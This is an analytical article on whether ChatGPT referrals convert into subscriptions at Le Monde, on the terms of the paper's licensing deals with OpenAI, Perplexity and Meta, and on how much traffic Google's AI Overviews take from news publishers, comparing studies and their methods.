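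Last-click attribution can also hide what a source contributes. Dreyfus told Brooker that young people come across Le Monde on social networks, move to its app a few years later and subscribe there. The app then gets the credit, and the social network's conversion rate looks worse than it should. The same might happen to chatbots. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported that BrightEdge, a search marketing company, had found "near-zero" direct conversions from AI search. It added that chatbots could still help people discover publishers they later return to directly.

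Publishers also have trouble counting visits from AI assistants, because many arrive with no record of their source. Langer found estimates that this affects anywhere from about a third to more than 90 per cent of AI visits, and most of these estimates were published by companies that sell analytics or related services. Google Analytics, which many websites use to count visitors, added a category for AI assistants in May 2026, but Google hasn't published the full list of assistants it covers. ChatGPT's measured conversion rate will be too high if the missing visitors are less likely to subscribe than those counted, for example because more of them are on phones, where it is harder to fill in a payment form.

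Bots are a further problem because they add visits but never subscribe. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) describes a website where the share of ChatGPT referrals that counted as "engaged" rose from 49 per cent in January to 90 per cent in May. Most of the rise came in mid-March, when the rules for filtering out bots changed. If half of a newspaper's recorded visitors from ChatGPT are bots, filtering them out doubles the conversion rate without adding any subscribers. A similar change in filtering could account for part of the sudden 3.5-fold rise in Dreyfus's multiples between April and June, though he has not mentioned one.

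### Figures from other publishers

The largest comparison for news is *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)*, from Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what visitors do on a website. The study covers one month of conversions on 1,277 publisher and news sites. The subscription rate was 1.34 per cent for visitors from AI services, 0.55 per cent for those from search, 0.41 per cent for people who came directly and 0.37 per cent for those from social media. AI visitors were 2.4 times as likely to subscribe as search visitors. The gap was wider for sign-ups, at 1.66 per cent for AI visitors and 0.15 per cent for search visitors.

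These figures are click-through rates for "smart events" that Clarity detects automatically, not counts of payments, so a person who pressed a subscribe button and gave up at the price may well be included. The true gap could be wider or narrower, depending on which visitors go on to pay. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Microsoft puts the rate for visitors from Copilot, its own chatbot, at 15 times the search rate and 17 times the direct rate, but given the rates above, 15 times the search rate would be 20 times the direct rate.

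The study has no separate figure for ChatGPT. Copilot had the highest subscription rate, followed by Perplexity at 7 times the rate of search visitors and Gemini at 3 times. If Microsoft included ChatGPT in this ranking, its visitors subscribed at no more than about 3 times the rate of search visitors, far below 13 times.

Other subscription publishers have made few figures public. *Do AI chatbots send higher quality traffic to publishers?*, by Owens, gives figures for a newsletter on the media business in mid-2025. About 9 per cent of visitors from ChatGPT signed up, compared with 4 per cent from Perplexity and 2.5 per cent from Google search. The sign-ups were free, and Owens didn't say how many visitors there were. An unnamed publisher had told Owens that visitors from AI chatbots were also much more likely to become paying subscribers.

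Marketing companies report both larger and smaller gaps for other kinds of website. Seer Interactive's *Case Study* covers one of the agency's clients, and Kaiser and Schulze cite its conversion rates of 15.9 per cent from ChatGPT and 1.8 per cent from unpaid search. They also cite ThoughtMetric, an analytics company, which found 6.7 against 3.9 per cent across 100 websites, and Adobe, which found that AI visitors converted 9 per cent less often than others. A company that sells help with AI visibility has a reason to publish results from a client with a large gap, because they advertise its services.

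| Source | What it counts | Conversion rate of AI visitors relative to search | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | subscriptions to Le Monde | 13 | OpenAI pays Le Monde |
| Seer Interactive | conversions for one client | 8.8 | sells marketing services |
| Owens | free sign-ups to one newsletter | 3.6 | none apparent |
| Microsoft Clarity | subscription events on 1,277 publisher sites | 2.4 | owns Copilot |
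| ThoughtMetric | conversions on 100 websites | 1.7 | sells analytics |
| Kaiser and Schulze | purchases at 973 online shops | 0.9 | first author works for the data supplier |

### Why shops may differ from newspapers

The last row comes from the most careful of these studies. Kaiser and Schulze used the shops' Google Analytics records from August 2024 to July 2025, which include more than 50,000 purchases by ChatGPT visitors and 164 million by others. Their main analysis covers the last six months. After adjusting for differences between websites, devices and months, they found that visits from unpaid search were 13 per cent more likely to end in a purchase than visits from ChatGPT. It is a coincidence that this figure is also 13. Visits from paid social media advertisements were 53 per cent less likely to end in a purchase than visits from ChatGPT.

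ChatGPT's deficit against search is small, and it was no longer statistically significant in five of the authors' checks. In a sixth, restricted to data points with at least 1,000 visits, ChatGPT came out slightly ahead. Its conversion rate was also rising during the year. The safest reading is that ChatGPT and Google visitors bought about equally often, which still rules out anything like a 13-fold lead in these shops. Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, which provided the data and sells market intelligence to clients that include technology platforms, but the authors say the company had no part in the design or the conclusions.

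Without an adjustment for differences between websites, ChatGPT's overall rate will look high if it sends more of its visitors to sites where people convert easily, even if its visitors are no keener than Google's on any given site. Microsoft Clarity pooled its 1,277 sites and mentions no such adjustment, so part of its 2.4-fold gap may come from the mix of sites. Le Monde's multiples don't have this problem because they concern one newspaper.

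The shop data don't support another possible explanation, that ChatGPT matches people with websites better than Google does. It may have an advantage because people often tell a chatbot more about what they need than they would type into Google. Better matches should mean that fewer visitors leave at once, but visitors from unpaid search were less likely than those from ChatGPT to leave without a second click. The search visitors also stayed longer and looked at more pages.

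On sites that sell complicated things, such as financial services or vehicles, visitors from ChatGPT converted more often than visitors from search. Kaiser and Schulze had three language models sort the categories by complexity, and news ended up among the simple ones, where ChatGPT did relatively badly. Le Monde's result doesn't fit that pattern, though choosing between two products isn't much like deciding whether to keep reading.

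Someone who asks a chatbot to compare espresso machines still has to visit a shop to buy one, but someone who asks about pensions may not need to read the article after getting an answer. Filtering should therefore be much stronger for news, and a newspaper should see a higher conversion rate from ChatGPT even if nothing else differs.

Shops also have less room for a large multiple because their conversion rates start higher. Many people who search for an espresso machine intend to buy one, while hardly anyone who looks up a pension reform intends to subscribe to a newspaper. The average shop in the study turned 3.3 per cent of its visits into sales, so visits from a source that did 13 times as well would have to end in a sale 43 per cent of the time. A newspaper that converts 0.02 per cent of its Google visitors would reach the same multiple with only 26 subscribers from every 10,000 ChatGPT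 visits.

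## What does Le Monde give and get in its deals with AI companies?

OpenAI pays Le Monde under a licensing deal, a contract in which an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles in answers, training, or both. ChatGPT can therefore earn the paper money even if none of its users subscribe. Le Monde hasn't published the price of its deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta.

### The three contracts

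In March 2024, Le Monde became the first French news organisation to sign a deal with a major AI company, OpenAI. The Media Leader's *OpenAI signs partnerships with Le Monde and El País* quotes an article in which Dreyfus and Jérôme Fenoglio, the paper's editorial director, explained the terms to readers. OpenAI may train its models on Le Monde's articles and use them in ChatGPT's answers, but the deal excludes photographs and news agency reports. In return, Le Monde said it receives "significant" revenue over several years, and its staff can use OpenAI's technology to develop new products. ChatGPT must also show the paper's logo, the article's title and a link whenever it uses an article as a reference.

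The fee had not been disclosed when Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Le Monde and Prisa Media for news content* covered the deal, and OpenAI's *Global news partnerships* gives neither a price nor an end date. The announcements also leave open what happens to models trained on Le Monde's articles when the contract ends. OpenAI can stop looking up the articles at that point, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

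Le Monde's May 2025 deal lets Perplexity use the newspaper's articles in answers but not to train models, and Perplexity links to each article it uses, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Snares 'Le Monde,' Will Help Readers Find Answers To Questions*. Le Monde also got to use Sonar, Perplexity's answer engine, on its own site and apps, where readers can now ask questions and get answers drawn only from Le Monde's reporting.

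Reuters' *France's Le Monde enters into content partnership with AI startup Perplexity* (2025) described the Perplexity deal as an exchange of content for technology that would also "support" publishers, but didn't name a sum. Donnelly's *Are AI Platforms’ Rev Shares a Good Move for Publishers?* explained that Perplexity has offered other publishers a share of its revenue instead of an upfront fee. Le Monde hasn't said which arrangement it has. It evidently receives some money, because Brooker counted the Perplexity deal among those whose revenue Le Monde shares with its journalists.

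In December 2025 Le Monde agreed to let Meta's assistant, Meta AI, use its stories in real time. Meta (2025) promised to link to the articles but did not mention a price, a duration or AI training. Reuters' *Meta strikes multiple AI deals with publishers* (2025) called the contracts "commercial AI data agreements", which suggests that Meta pays for the material but doesn't show how much.

Meta's payments for other uses of French news are a separate matter. French law gives press publishers "neighbouring rights", which entitle them to payment when online platforms reuse their articles. Meta had an agreement on these rights with APIG, the press alliance that includes Le Monde, but it covered uses only up to 31 January 2025. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority, the two sides then failed to agree on how much Meta should pay or which uses and services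 a new agreement should cover. Ten months after the old agreement lapsed, Meta was willing to pay Le Monde for using its content in chatbot answers.

### How an article becomes an answer

When the reader in Lyon asks about pensions, ChatGPT turns her question into search queries. An index of the web returns pages that seem relevant, and the system fetches text from some of them. It places passages from that text in the model's input, next to her question. The model writes a few sentences based on those passages, and the app adds links to the pages.

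Each stage depends on bots, programs that visit websites automatically. Toshit Panigrahi, head of the data marketplace TollBit, explained to Digiday that some bots build the search index, some fetch pages for a particular answer, and others collect text for training. Le Monde blocks nearly all of them under a rule of "no deal, no crawl". By June 2026 it had made exceptions only for OpenAI, Meta and Perplexity, according to Digiday's *Le Monde blocked the bots*. A licence therefore gives an AI company access to the site as well as legal permission to use its content.

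Dreyfus's demand for systematic citation applies only once ChatGPT has used a Le Monde article. The reader should then see where the information came from. The published terms allow OpenAI to treat the paper as "one of the major references" for its answers, but they don't oblige it to choose a Le Monde article over a rival's or guarantee that readers will tap the link.

Even so, the demand is worth making, because a paper whose reporting appears without its name gets neither visitors nor publicity. In a study summarised in Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026), ChatGPT covered newsrooms' distinctive content in 54 per cent of its responses but almost never credited the newsroom.

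The demand has a gap because OpenAI may also train on the articles. If ChatGPT answers from what a model learned in training, it may not fetch a page, and then there is no reference to attach the logo and link to. The Perplexity contract avoids this problem by excluding training.

AI models also don't always cite their sources, even when told to. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models with explicit instructions to cite whatever they consulted, and citation rates still ranged from 86 per cent for Hindi news to about 94 per cent for the best-served regions. Models that cited more often were not significantly more accurate, though with only six models the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The paper also refers to earlier research in which citations often failed to support the claims beside them. If ChatGPT attaches Le Monde's logo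 to a mistake, readers may blame the newspaper.

Le Monde can't fully check how its partners use its work. Paul Laleu, its chief technology officer, told Digiday that the usage data they send is "not complete" compared with what Google provides about search. He would also like AI assistants to be able to prove that they are fetching an article for a subscriber. Le Monde could then give the assistant the full text, and the subscriber could read it without visiting the paper's site.

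### A quarter for the journalists

Le Monde gives its staff journalists 25 per cent of the revenue from the three deals as a yearly bonus. Briefly's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists* reports that the share has no ceiling and describes it as part of a wider pattern of agreements between French publishers and unions. Some of the other agreements pay a fixed sum of several hundred euros a year.

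French law requires publishers to pass on an "appropriate and equitable" part of their neighbouring-rights income but doesn't set the amount. Each company negotiates the share with its unions, and if they can't agree, either side can ask a commission to help them compromise, according to a decision published by the Ministère de la Culture. In 2024 Le Monde promised its newsroom a share of the part of the OpenAI fee that covers neighbouring rights. Brooker and Briefly both report the newsroom's share as 25 per cent of all licensing revenue, which would be more generous unless Le Monde treats the entire fee as neighbouring rights.

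Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, shared out neighbouring-rights money as a flat payment in 2022, after a deal with Google. Every journalist in its network, including freelancers and people on short contracts, would get at least €275 a year. The union SNJ-CGT (2022) signed after seven meetings with management and complained that the agreement had been difficult to reach. A flat sum protects journalists if the platforms pay less than expected, but they don't benefit if the payments grow, as they would with a percentage. An amendment submitted to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, would have required every publisher to share at least 25 per cent of its neighbouring-rights income.

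Most newsroom unions in the United States haven't seen the terms of their employers' AI deals, according to Briefly. At Business Insider, whose owner Axel Springer was among OpenAI's first news partners, the union asked to see them. Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights, journalists at ABC* quotes the union's letter, which said that OpenAI "may be downplaying rather than elevating our works". The union was worried about the prominence of its members' work, and Dreyfus says Le Monde's contracts have improved prominence.

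Staff can also use the percentage to estimate the secret fee. If Le Monde divides the money equally among a newsroom of 570, an employee can multiply their bonus by 570 and then by four. A bonus of €1,000 would imply licensing revenue of about €2.3 million a year.

### Fees and subscriptions

Dreyfus tends to mention licensing revenue and new subscribers together, but either could justify a deal without the other. The value of a deal to Le Monde is roughly

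licence fee after the journalists' share + income from extra subscribers − income from subscribers lost

"Extra subscribers" should include only people who subscribe because of the contract, since ChatGPT also links to publishers that have no contract. "Subscribers lost" should include only those Le Monde could have kept by refusing to sign. If ChatGPT can use other newspapers to explain the pension reform, refusing may not bring many readers back.

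Two American deals suggest how large Le Monde's fee might be. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, reportedly got a deal worth more than $250 million from OpenAI, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Donnelly put OpenAI's payments to the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at about $16 million a year (roughly €13.8 million), which equals 4.5 per cent of the Le Monde group's 2025 revenue of €306.2 million. Both companies are much larger than Le Monde and publish mainly in English, so Le Monde's fee is probably much lower.

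The table shows what different amounts would be worth to Le Monde. It assumes that 570 people split the journalists' quarter equally and that each digital subscriber brings in €144 a year. The first row is the amount at which Le Monde's formula would match AFP's €275, and the last is Dotdash Meredith's fee.

| Licensing revenue per year | Bonus per newsroom employee | Kept by Le Monde | Digital subscribers who would bring in as much |
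|---|---|---|---|
| €0.63 million | €275 | €0.47 million | 3,300 |
| €1 million | €439 | €0.75 million | 5,200 |
| €5 million | €2,190 | €3.75 million | 26,000 |
| €13.8 million | €6,050 | €10.35 million | 71,900 |

Even €1 million a year would therefore be worth as much to Le Monde as 5,200 people subscribing for a full year. If ChatGPT's traffic is as small as Dreyfus has suggested, the OpenAI fee could easily be worth more than the subscriptions his multiples are about. But the fee doesn't count towards Le Monde's 2027 target for digital subscriptions, which may be one reason he prefers to talk about subscribers.

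### Do contracts bring more citations?

Dreyfus told Brooker that Le Monde is "much better referenced" by its AI partners. He may well be right, since the paper gets a larger audience from ChatGPT than its French rivals do. But it is also one of the best-known French-language newspapers, and chatbots might cite it often even without a contract.

Le Monde's blocking of bots makes the effect of a contract harder to judge. If a bot can't read the site before a deal and can read it afterwards, citations should rise even if the AI company doesn't favour its partners. Le Monde could have got that increase without a contract by letting the bots in for free. It isn't clear how much this mattered for OpenAI in 2024, because the paper's first measure, in 2023, was aimed at training. It probably mattered more for companies that signed later, when the blocking was nearly total.

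British evidence also suggests that access matters. In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. Reputation alone is unlikely to explain that. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) noted that AI companies pay some outlets, and that their tools prioritise those outlets and exclude others that block access.

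Early evidence suggested that OpenAI favoured its partners. A journalist at Poynter (2024) checked the first 100 links from ChatGPT searches on one day shortly before the American presidential election, and found that only 32 led to sources without an OpenAI deal. In the same article, Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute warned against relying on anecdotes, but said a preference for partners would not be surprising.

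*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) uses much more data. It found that models from the same company tended to cite the same news sites, which could be because contracts steered citations or because each company used its own search system. About 19 per cent of the citations from OpenAI's models went to news sites, compared with 7 to 9 per cent from Perplexity's. But Perplexity's models cited many more pages in each answer, so they gave between 0.6 and 0.9 news citations per response, while OpenAI's gave about 0.3. Either company could therefore look like the better partner for a publisher, depending on which measure is used.

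BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5 per cent of ChatGPT's news citations, a much higher share than on other platforms. BuzzStream, which sells software for publicity campaigns, warned that this was more correlation than causation. It counted 17 publishers signed by OpenAI and only one by Google. Seven of the ten news sites cited most often across the whole study were OpenAI partners, so OpenAI may have signed the publishers that chatbots already cited often.

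OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) covers 129.3 million citations on seven platforms. Pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal got 48 per cent more citations on ChatGPT than pages from publishers without one, but they also got 46 per cent more across all seven platforms. OpenAI's contracts don't bind the other AI companies, so most of this lead must come from something else, such as the publishers' reputations or the kinds of article they produce. The difference specific to ChatGPT is only about 1.4 per cent (1.48 divided by 1.46). The figure for all platforms includes ChatGPT, which hides some of the difference, but even if ChatGPT supplied half of all the citations, that difference would still be under 3 per cent.

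Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, which sell services to people who want to be mentioned by AI tools and journalists, nevertheless concluded that OpenAI "visibly rewards" its partners. Their press release, carried by WBOC as *Press Ranger and OtterlyAI Release Study*, says that a licence isn't necessary for visibility and that unlicensed sites such as Healthline are among those cited most. It also says that buying guides, product reviews and similar articles made up 46.9 per cent of the licensed publishers' citations. Le Monde's political reporting might benefit either more or less from a contract than those articles do.

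None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of a contract from that of reputation. Le Monde's three signing dates would allow a better test. If contracts matter, Perplexity should have started citing the paper more after May 2025, while ChatGPT, whose contract was already a year old, should have changed little then. Meta AI should have started citing it more in December. A rise in reputation would show up on all three services at once. Researchers would need to ask the services the same French questions before and after each date, and also count citations of papers that signed nothing, in case the services had started citing more news in general.

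### OpenAI pays the paper that praises it

Dreyfus speaks well of ChatGPT, and OpenAI pays his company. He has a reason to make a deal he signed look successful, and Le Monde gains if the partnership lasts. The journalists who report on OpenAI also have a financial interest, because they get a bonus that depends partly on its money. In 2024, Le Monde promised that its reporters would remain free to investigate OpenAI and said it would do more such reporting.

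Le Monde also has a reason to understate what it gains from ChatGPT, because it will presumably want a higher fee when its OpenAI contract comes up for renewal. Dreyfus gave OpenAI an argument for paying less when he announced the 13-fold figure. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI according to Axios' *The one thing AI can't make* (2026), has an incentive to play down the benefits of ChatGPT and has just as much of a stake in the question.

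But Le Monde is also negotiating with Google. Dreyfus told INfluencia that the paper was in direct discussions with the company about algorithms and payments, as Search Engine Journal reported. Laleu expects licensing deals with all the big AI companies. A figure suggesting that ChatGPT does more for the paper than Google does is useful in those talks. So his willingness to say something convenient for OpenAI is only weak evidence that the 13 is true, though this doesn't mean it is false.

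His advice to other publishers is harder to explain by self-interest. He told Brooker that the lack of completed deals in France made him "worried for the economy of our industry". Meta (2026) had announced a partnership with Le Figaro, one of Le Monde's main rivals, the month before, so the situation was already changing. Still, France looks slow given that *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* counted roughly 280 licensing deals between AI companies and rights holders of all kinds by April.

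If a contract with OpenAI moved a newspaper up in ChatGPT's answers, Le Monde would lose some of its advantage each time a French rival signed one. Dreyfus may think the advantage comes mostly from the paper's reputation and would survive, or that it is worth giving up to make it normal for AI companies to pay publishers. When Le Monde signed with OpenAI, it said the agreement would make it harder for other AI companies to refuse to negotiate, and that argument gets stronger with each publisher that is paid.

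## How much traffic have AI summaries taken from news sites?

When the reader in Lyon types her pension question into Google, an AI Overview may answer it above the links. If the answer satisfies her, she doesn't click, and the newspaper whose article Google used loses that visit and any others it might have led to. The summary contains links of its own, but Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used American browsing records from March 2025, found that people clicked one of them on only 1 per cent of their visits to a page with a summary.

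### Clicks, search visits and total visits

News reports use "traffic loss" for three different quantities: the fall in clicks on searches that show a summary, the fall in all visits from search, and the fall in visits from all sources. If nothing else changes, they are related like this:

fall in search visits = fall in clicks on searches with a summary × share of search visits that those searches used to supply

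fall in all visits = fall in search visits × share of all visits that come from search

Bérengère Farcot, head of marketing and audience at the Swiss daily Le Temps, said in mind Media's *AI Overviews en France* (2026) that her team checked which of the paper's most successful search queries triggered an AI Overview. On news queries that did, the share of people who clicked through to Le Temps fell from 7.2 to 4.3 per cent, a drop of 40 per cent. But only about 13.5 per cent of news queries showed an Overview. If those queries used to bring in as many visits as the average news query, the paper lost about 5 per cent of its visits from news searches (0.40 × 0.135).

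Google supplies nearly 70 per cent of Le Temps's traffic, mostly through Discover, so search must supply less than 35 per cent. A 5 per cent fall in search visits would cut total traffic by less than 2 per cent. Total traffic actually stayed at about 15 million page views a month, which Farcot attributed partly to more visits from Discover.

### Hiding the summaries at random

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install an extension in their desktop Chrome browsers for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It left Google unchanged for another 396. Over 95 per cent of people in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

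On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. The summaries therefore removed 38 per cent of the clicks. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. A June revision of the study changed the figure to 39.8 per cent, according to PPC Land, a news site on online marketing. People cite this study for a loss of "about 40 per cent", but that is the drop in clicks on searches that triggered a summary, not in publishers' total traffic or even their search traffic.

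Summaries appeared on about 42 per cent of searches. Across all searches, people who saw summaries clicked 0.52 times per search, 19 per cent less than the 0.64 for people who didn't. Over the two weeks, they clicked 15 per cent less in total (51 times per person against 60). The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode for every search, and they clicked 0.36 times per search. That suggests AI Mode would take more traffic from publishers than summaries do, though many people in this group dropped out or found ways round the extension.

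Nearly all of the loss came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than four-fifths of them. Clicks on the first ordinary result below such a summary fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Summaries further down made no measurable difference. Google chooses where each summary appears, so searches with a summary at the top may differ from the rest in other ways, but a newspaper that usually ranks first probably stands to lose the most clicks.

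The experiment didn't measure news sites separately, and it left out phones, where a summary fills more of the screen. It is still the best available guide to how much a summary reduces clicks, because people were randomly assigned to see summaries or not.

### Wikipedia before and after

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the uneven launch of AI Overviews as a natural experiment. Google made them standard for American users in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in 2025. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition are in Germany. The paper therefore compares search visits to some 500,000 English articles with search visits to the same articles in German, from December 2023 to December 2024.

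Average monthly search visits to an English article fell from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 after it, or by 15.7 per cent. But visits to the German versions also fell, by 10.8 per cent, although few of their readers had AI Overviews. The estimated effect is the part of the English fall that the German articles didn't share:

1 − (0.843 ÷ 0.892) = 5.5 per cent

A similar comparison with French gives 4.8 per cent. Looking only at English Wikipedia before and after the launch would have made the loss from the summaries seem about three times as large.

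The 5 per cent is an average that includes many people who had no summaries, since most visitors to English Wikipedia were outside the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, they made about 13 per cent fewer visits from search (5.1 ÷ 0.4), close to the 15 to 19 per cent in the experiment. Summaries were probably also rarer in 2024. Even in March 2025, Pew found them on only 18 per cent of searches.

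This method works only if English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. The paper's checks mostly support that, but the result clearly depends a lot on the choice of comparison. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5 per cent, which the paper treats as evidence only of the effect's direction because Japanese Wikipedia has a very different audience.

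### Searches with and without a summary

Most other studies compare searches that show a summary with searches that don't. Pew Research Center examined 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of pages with a summary and 15 per cent of pages without one, so the rate was 47 per cent lower with a summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary (26 per cent) than after a page without one (16 per cent).

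Google said Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Comparisons like Pew's do have a weakness, because Google shows summaries mostly on questions, and people with simple questions may click less anyway. Pew's figure may therefore be too high, but the randomised experiment suggests it's probably not by much. When the extension hid the summaries, searches that would have shown one still led to 0.61 clicks, compared with 0.66 for other searches.

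European figures are similar. Sistrix, a German search analytics company, found AI Overviews on about 20 per cent of searches in Germany. According to mind Media, 33 per cent of result pages with a summary led to an ordinary click, compared with 57 per cent of those without one, a fall of 42 per cent. The click rate for the top result fell further, from 27 to 11 per cent. *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* (Brooker, 2025) describes a study of British publishers by Authoritas, a search marketing company, which found that clickthrough fell by almost 50 per cent per query. The study was submitted as evidence by a group complaining about Google to the British competition regulator, and the group had a reason to choose a large number.

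### Falls with several causes

Publishers' total search visits have fallen by more than the experiments would predict. In Chartbeat's figures, page views from Google search fell 33 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025. Piano, an analytics company with many French clients, found that media sites got 36 per cent fewer visits from search in 2025 than in 2024.

These falls include the effects of other changes in those years. Google changed how it ranks websites, some people asked chatbots instead of searching, and 2025 had fewer big elections than 2024. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that direct visits to news publishers also declined after AI Overviews arrived in the United States. A summary on Google doesn't explain why fewer people type in a newspaper's address, so news sites were probably losing readers for other reasons as well.

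Total visits fell much less than visits from search. Piano's figures show a 9 per cent fall in the total, while Chartbeat found 6 per cent fewer weekly page views in 2025 than in 2024, which it called normal variation. Over the two years to March 2026, small publishers, with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, lost 60 per cent of their Google search traffic, while large ones, with more than 100,000, lost 22 per cent.

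Headlines can also report the worst case. heise online's *Google's AI overviews cause up to 25 percent drop in traffic* was about a survey of 19 American members of Digital Content Next, a publishers' lobby group. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives the median fall in Google search referrals in that survey as 10 per cent over eight weeks in mid-2025. That figure is a year-on-year comparison, so it doesn't separate the effect of AI summaries from other changes between the two years.

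| Source | Comparison | Fall in clicks on searches with a summary | Fall in all search visits | Fall in all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | random groups, US, 2026 | 38% | 15–19% | no figure |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Wikipedia editions, 2024 | no figure | 5% | no figure |
| Pew Research Center | searches with and without summaries, US, 2025 | 47% | no figure | no figure |
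| Sistrix | searches with and without summaries, Germany | 42% | no figure | no figure |
| Le Temps | before and after, Switzerland | 40% | no figure | stable |
| Digital Content Next | year on year, US, mid-2025 | no figure | 10% (median) | no figure |
| Chartbeat | year on year, worldwide, 2025 | no figure | 33% | 6% |
| Piano | year on year, 2025 | no figure | 36% | 9% |

Only the first two comparisons can separate the effect of summaries from other changes over time, and the Wikipedia comparison does so less reliably. So the two year-on-year falls of about a third are not evidence that summaries cut any site's search traffic by a third.

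### Google's defence

Google says that summaries help websites. In response to a publisher's lawsuit, spokesman Jose Castaneda said that people "find Search more helpful and use it more", which creates new opportunities for them to discover content, Campaign Asia's *‘The weather is changing’* reported. Google also says that it sends a stable number of ordinary clicks to websites. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* contrasts this claim with Chartbeat's figures.

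Clicks per search fell from 0.64 to 0.52, so people would have to search 23 per cent more for total clicks to stay the same. In the experiment, people who saw summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks, compared with 93 for those who didn't. The difference could easily be chance, and the estimate is too rough to rule out a much larger increase. But people who saw summaries still clicked through to fewer websites in total. New search habits may take longer than two weeks to form, so the experiment doesn't fully settle whether extra searches could make up for the lost clicks.

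Google's claim could also be true of the web as a whole but not of newspapers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention research in which Reddit communities became more active after AI Overviews arrived. Reddit is among the sites the summaries link to most, so some clicks may have moved there from other websites.

Google also argues that AI Overviews bring websites "higher-quality clicks", in the words of Liz Reid, who runs its search product. If the summaries mainly turned away people who would have left at once, hiding the summaries should have brought many such people back. But Agarwal and Sen found that the extra visitors were no more likely to press the back button or leave within ten seconds, and that they spent about as long on the page.

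But none of these measures shows whether anyone subscribed, and Piano's subscription figures partly support Google. As search visits fell by 36 per cent, new-subscription revenue per search visitor rose by 31 per cent. Together, these changes imply a 16 per cent fall in revenue (0.64 × 1.31 = 0.84), which matches the fall Piano reported. The lost visitors were therefore worth a little under half as much as the average search visitor. This fits the filtering described earlier, in which casual readers are the first to stop clicking, though publishers may also have changed their prices or paywalls that year.

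### The Arcom estimate

APIG, the French press alliance, cited a much larger loss in its August complaint about Google. The estimate came from Arcom, France's audiovisual and digital regulator, and covered European countries that already had AI Overviews. According to PPC Land, Arcom put the traffic loss due to summaries at 33 to 38 per cent. In the English translation of APIG's statement in CEPIC's *Google's AI services* (2026), however, "between 33% and 38% of traffic loss is attributable" to summaries, which would mean they caused about a third of a loss of unknown size. The statement doesn't name the countries or describe the method.

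Dreyfus took the figure as the size of the loss but objected that it applied only to visits from Google search. If search supplies about half of all visits, as he estimates, a 33 to 38 per cent fall in search visits would cut total visits by about 17 to 19 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but he may have conceded too much. A July 2026 report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, also says that most of the online news audience comes from search engines and only a quarter comes directly. Both statements may include visits from Google Discover. The consultant Virginie Clève told mind Media that Discover supplies 75 to 90 per cent of the traffic French editorial sites get from Google's search results, news service and Discover combined. If Dreyfus's half does include Discover, then on Clève's figures search results supply at most a quarter of it, or 12.5 per cent of all visits.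 Losing 38 per cent of those would cut the total by less than 5 per cent.

Summaries alone also seem unlikely to have reduced search visits by a third. If a summary removes 40 per cent of a search's clicks, a 33 per cent fall would require summaries on the searches that used to supply 83 per cent of search visits. But Le Temps found Overviews on 15 per cent of its queries. Arcom's figure may instead describe the fall in clicks on searches with a summary, since it is close to what other studies found for those searches.

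| What 33–38% might mean | Search visits lost | All visits lost if search supplies half | All visits lost if search supplies a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in all search visits | 33–38% | 17–19% | 7–8% |
| Summaries' share of a 33% fall in search visits, as in Chartbeat's figures | 11–13% | 5–6% | 2–3% |
| Fall in clicks on searches with a summary, if they supplied 20% of search visits | 7–8% | 3–4% | 1–2% |

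Dreyfus's calculation also treats all visits as equal. A subscriber who opens Le Monde five times a day makes about 150 visits a month and can't subscribe again, while someone who finds the paper through Google for the first time may make only one. If a newspaper gets half of its visits but 80 per cent of its first-time readers from search, a 35 per cent fall in search visits would cut its total visits by 17.5 per cent and its new readers by 28 per cent. The paper might not notice the effect on subscriptions for years, because many people read for a long time before they pay.

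A visit can earn a subscription paper more from subscriptions than from advertising. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's assumptions imply advertising revenue of roughly one to three US cents per page view. If 0.02 per cent of search visitors subscribe, as in the invented example used earlier, and each pays Le Monde €144 a year, an average search visit brings in about three euro cents of subscription revenue in the first year, and more if subscribers stay.

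### Breaking news, recipes and health advice

AI summaries have probably taken less traffic from breaking news than from service articles, which answer practical questions about things like health or cooking. Google can find how long to boil an egg in thousands of pages that rarely change, while someone following an election wants the latest results and may come back for more an hour later. According to Search Engine Journal, Florent Rimbert of APIG said that Google remains cautious about summarising breaking news.

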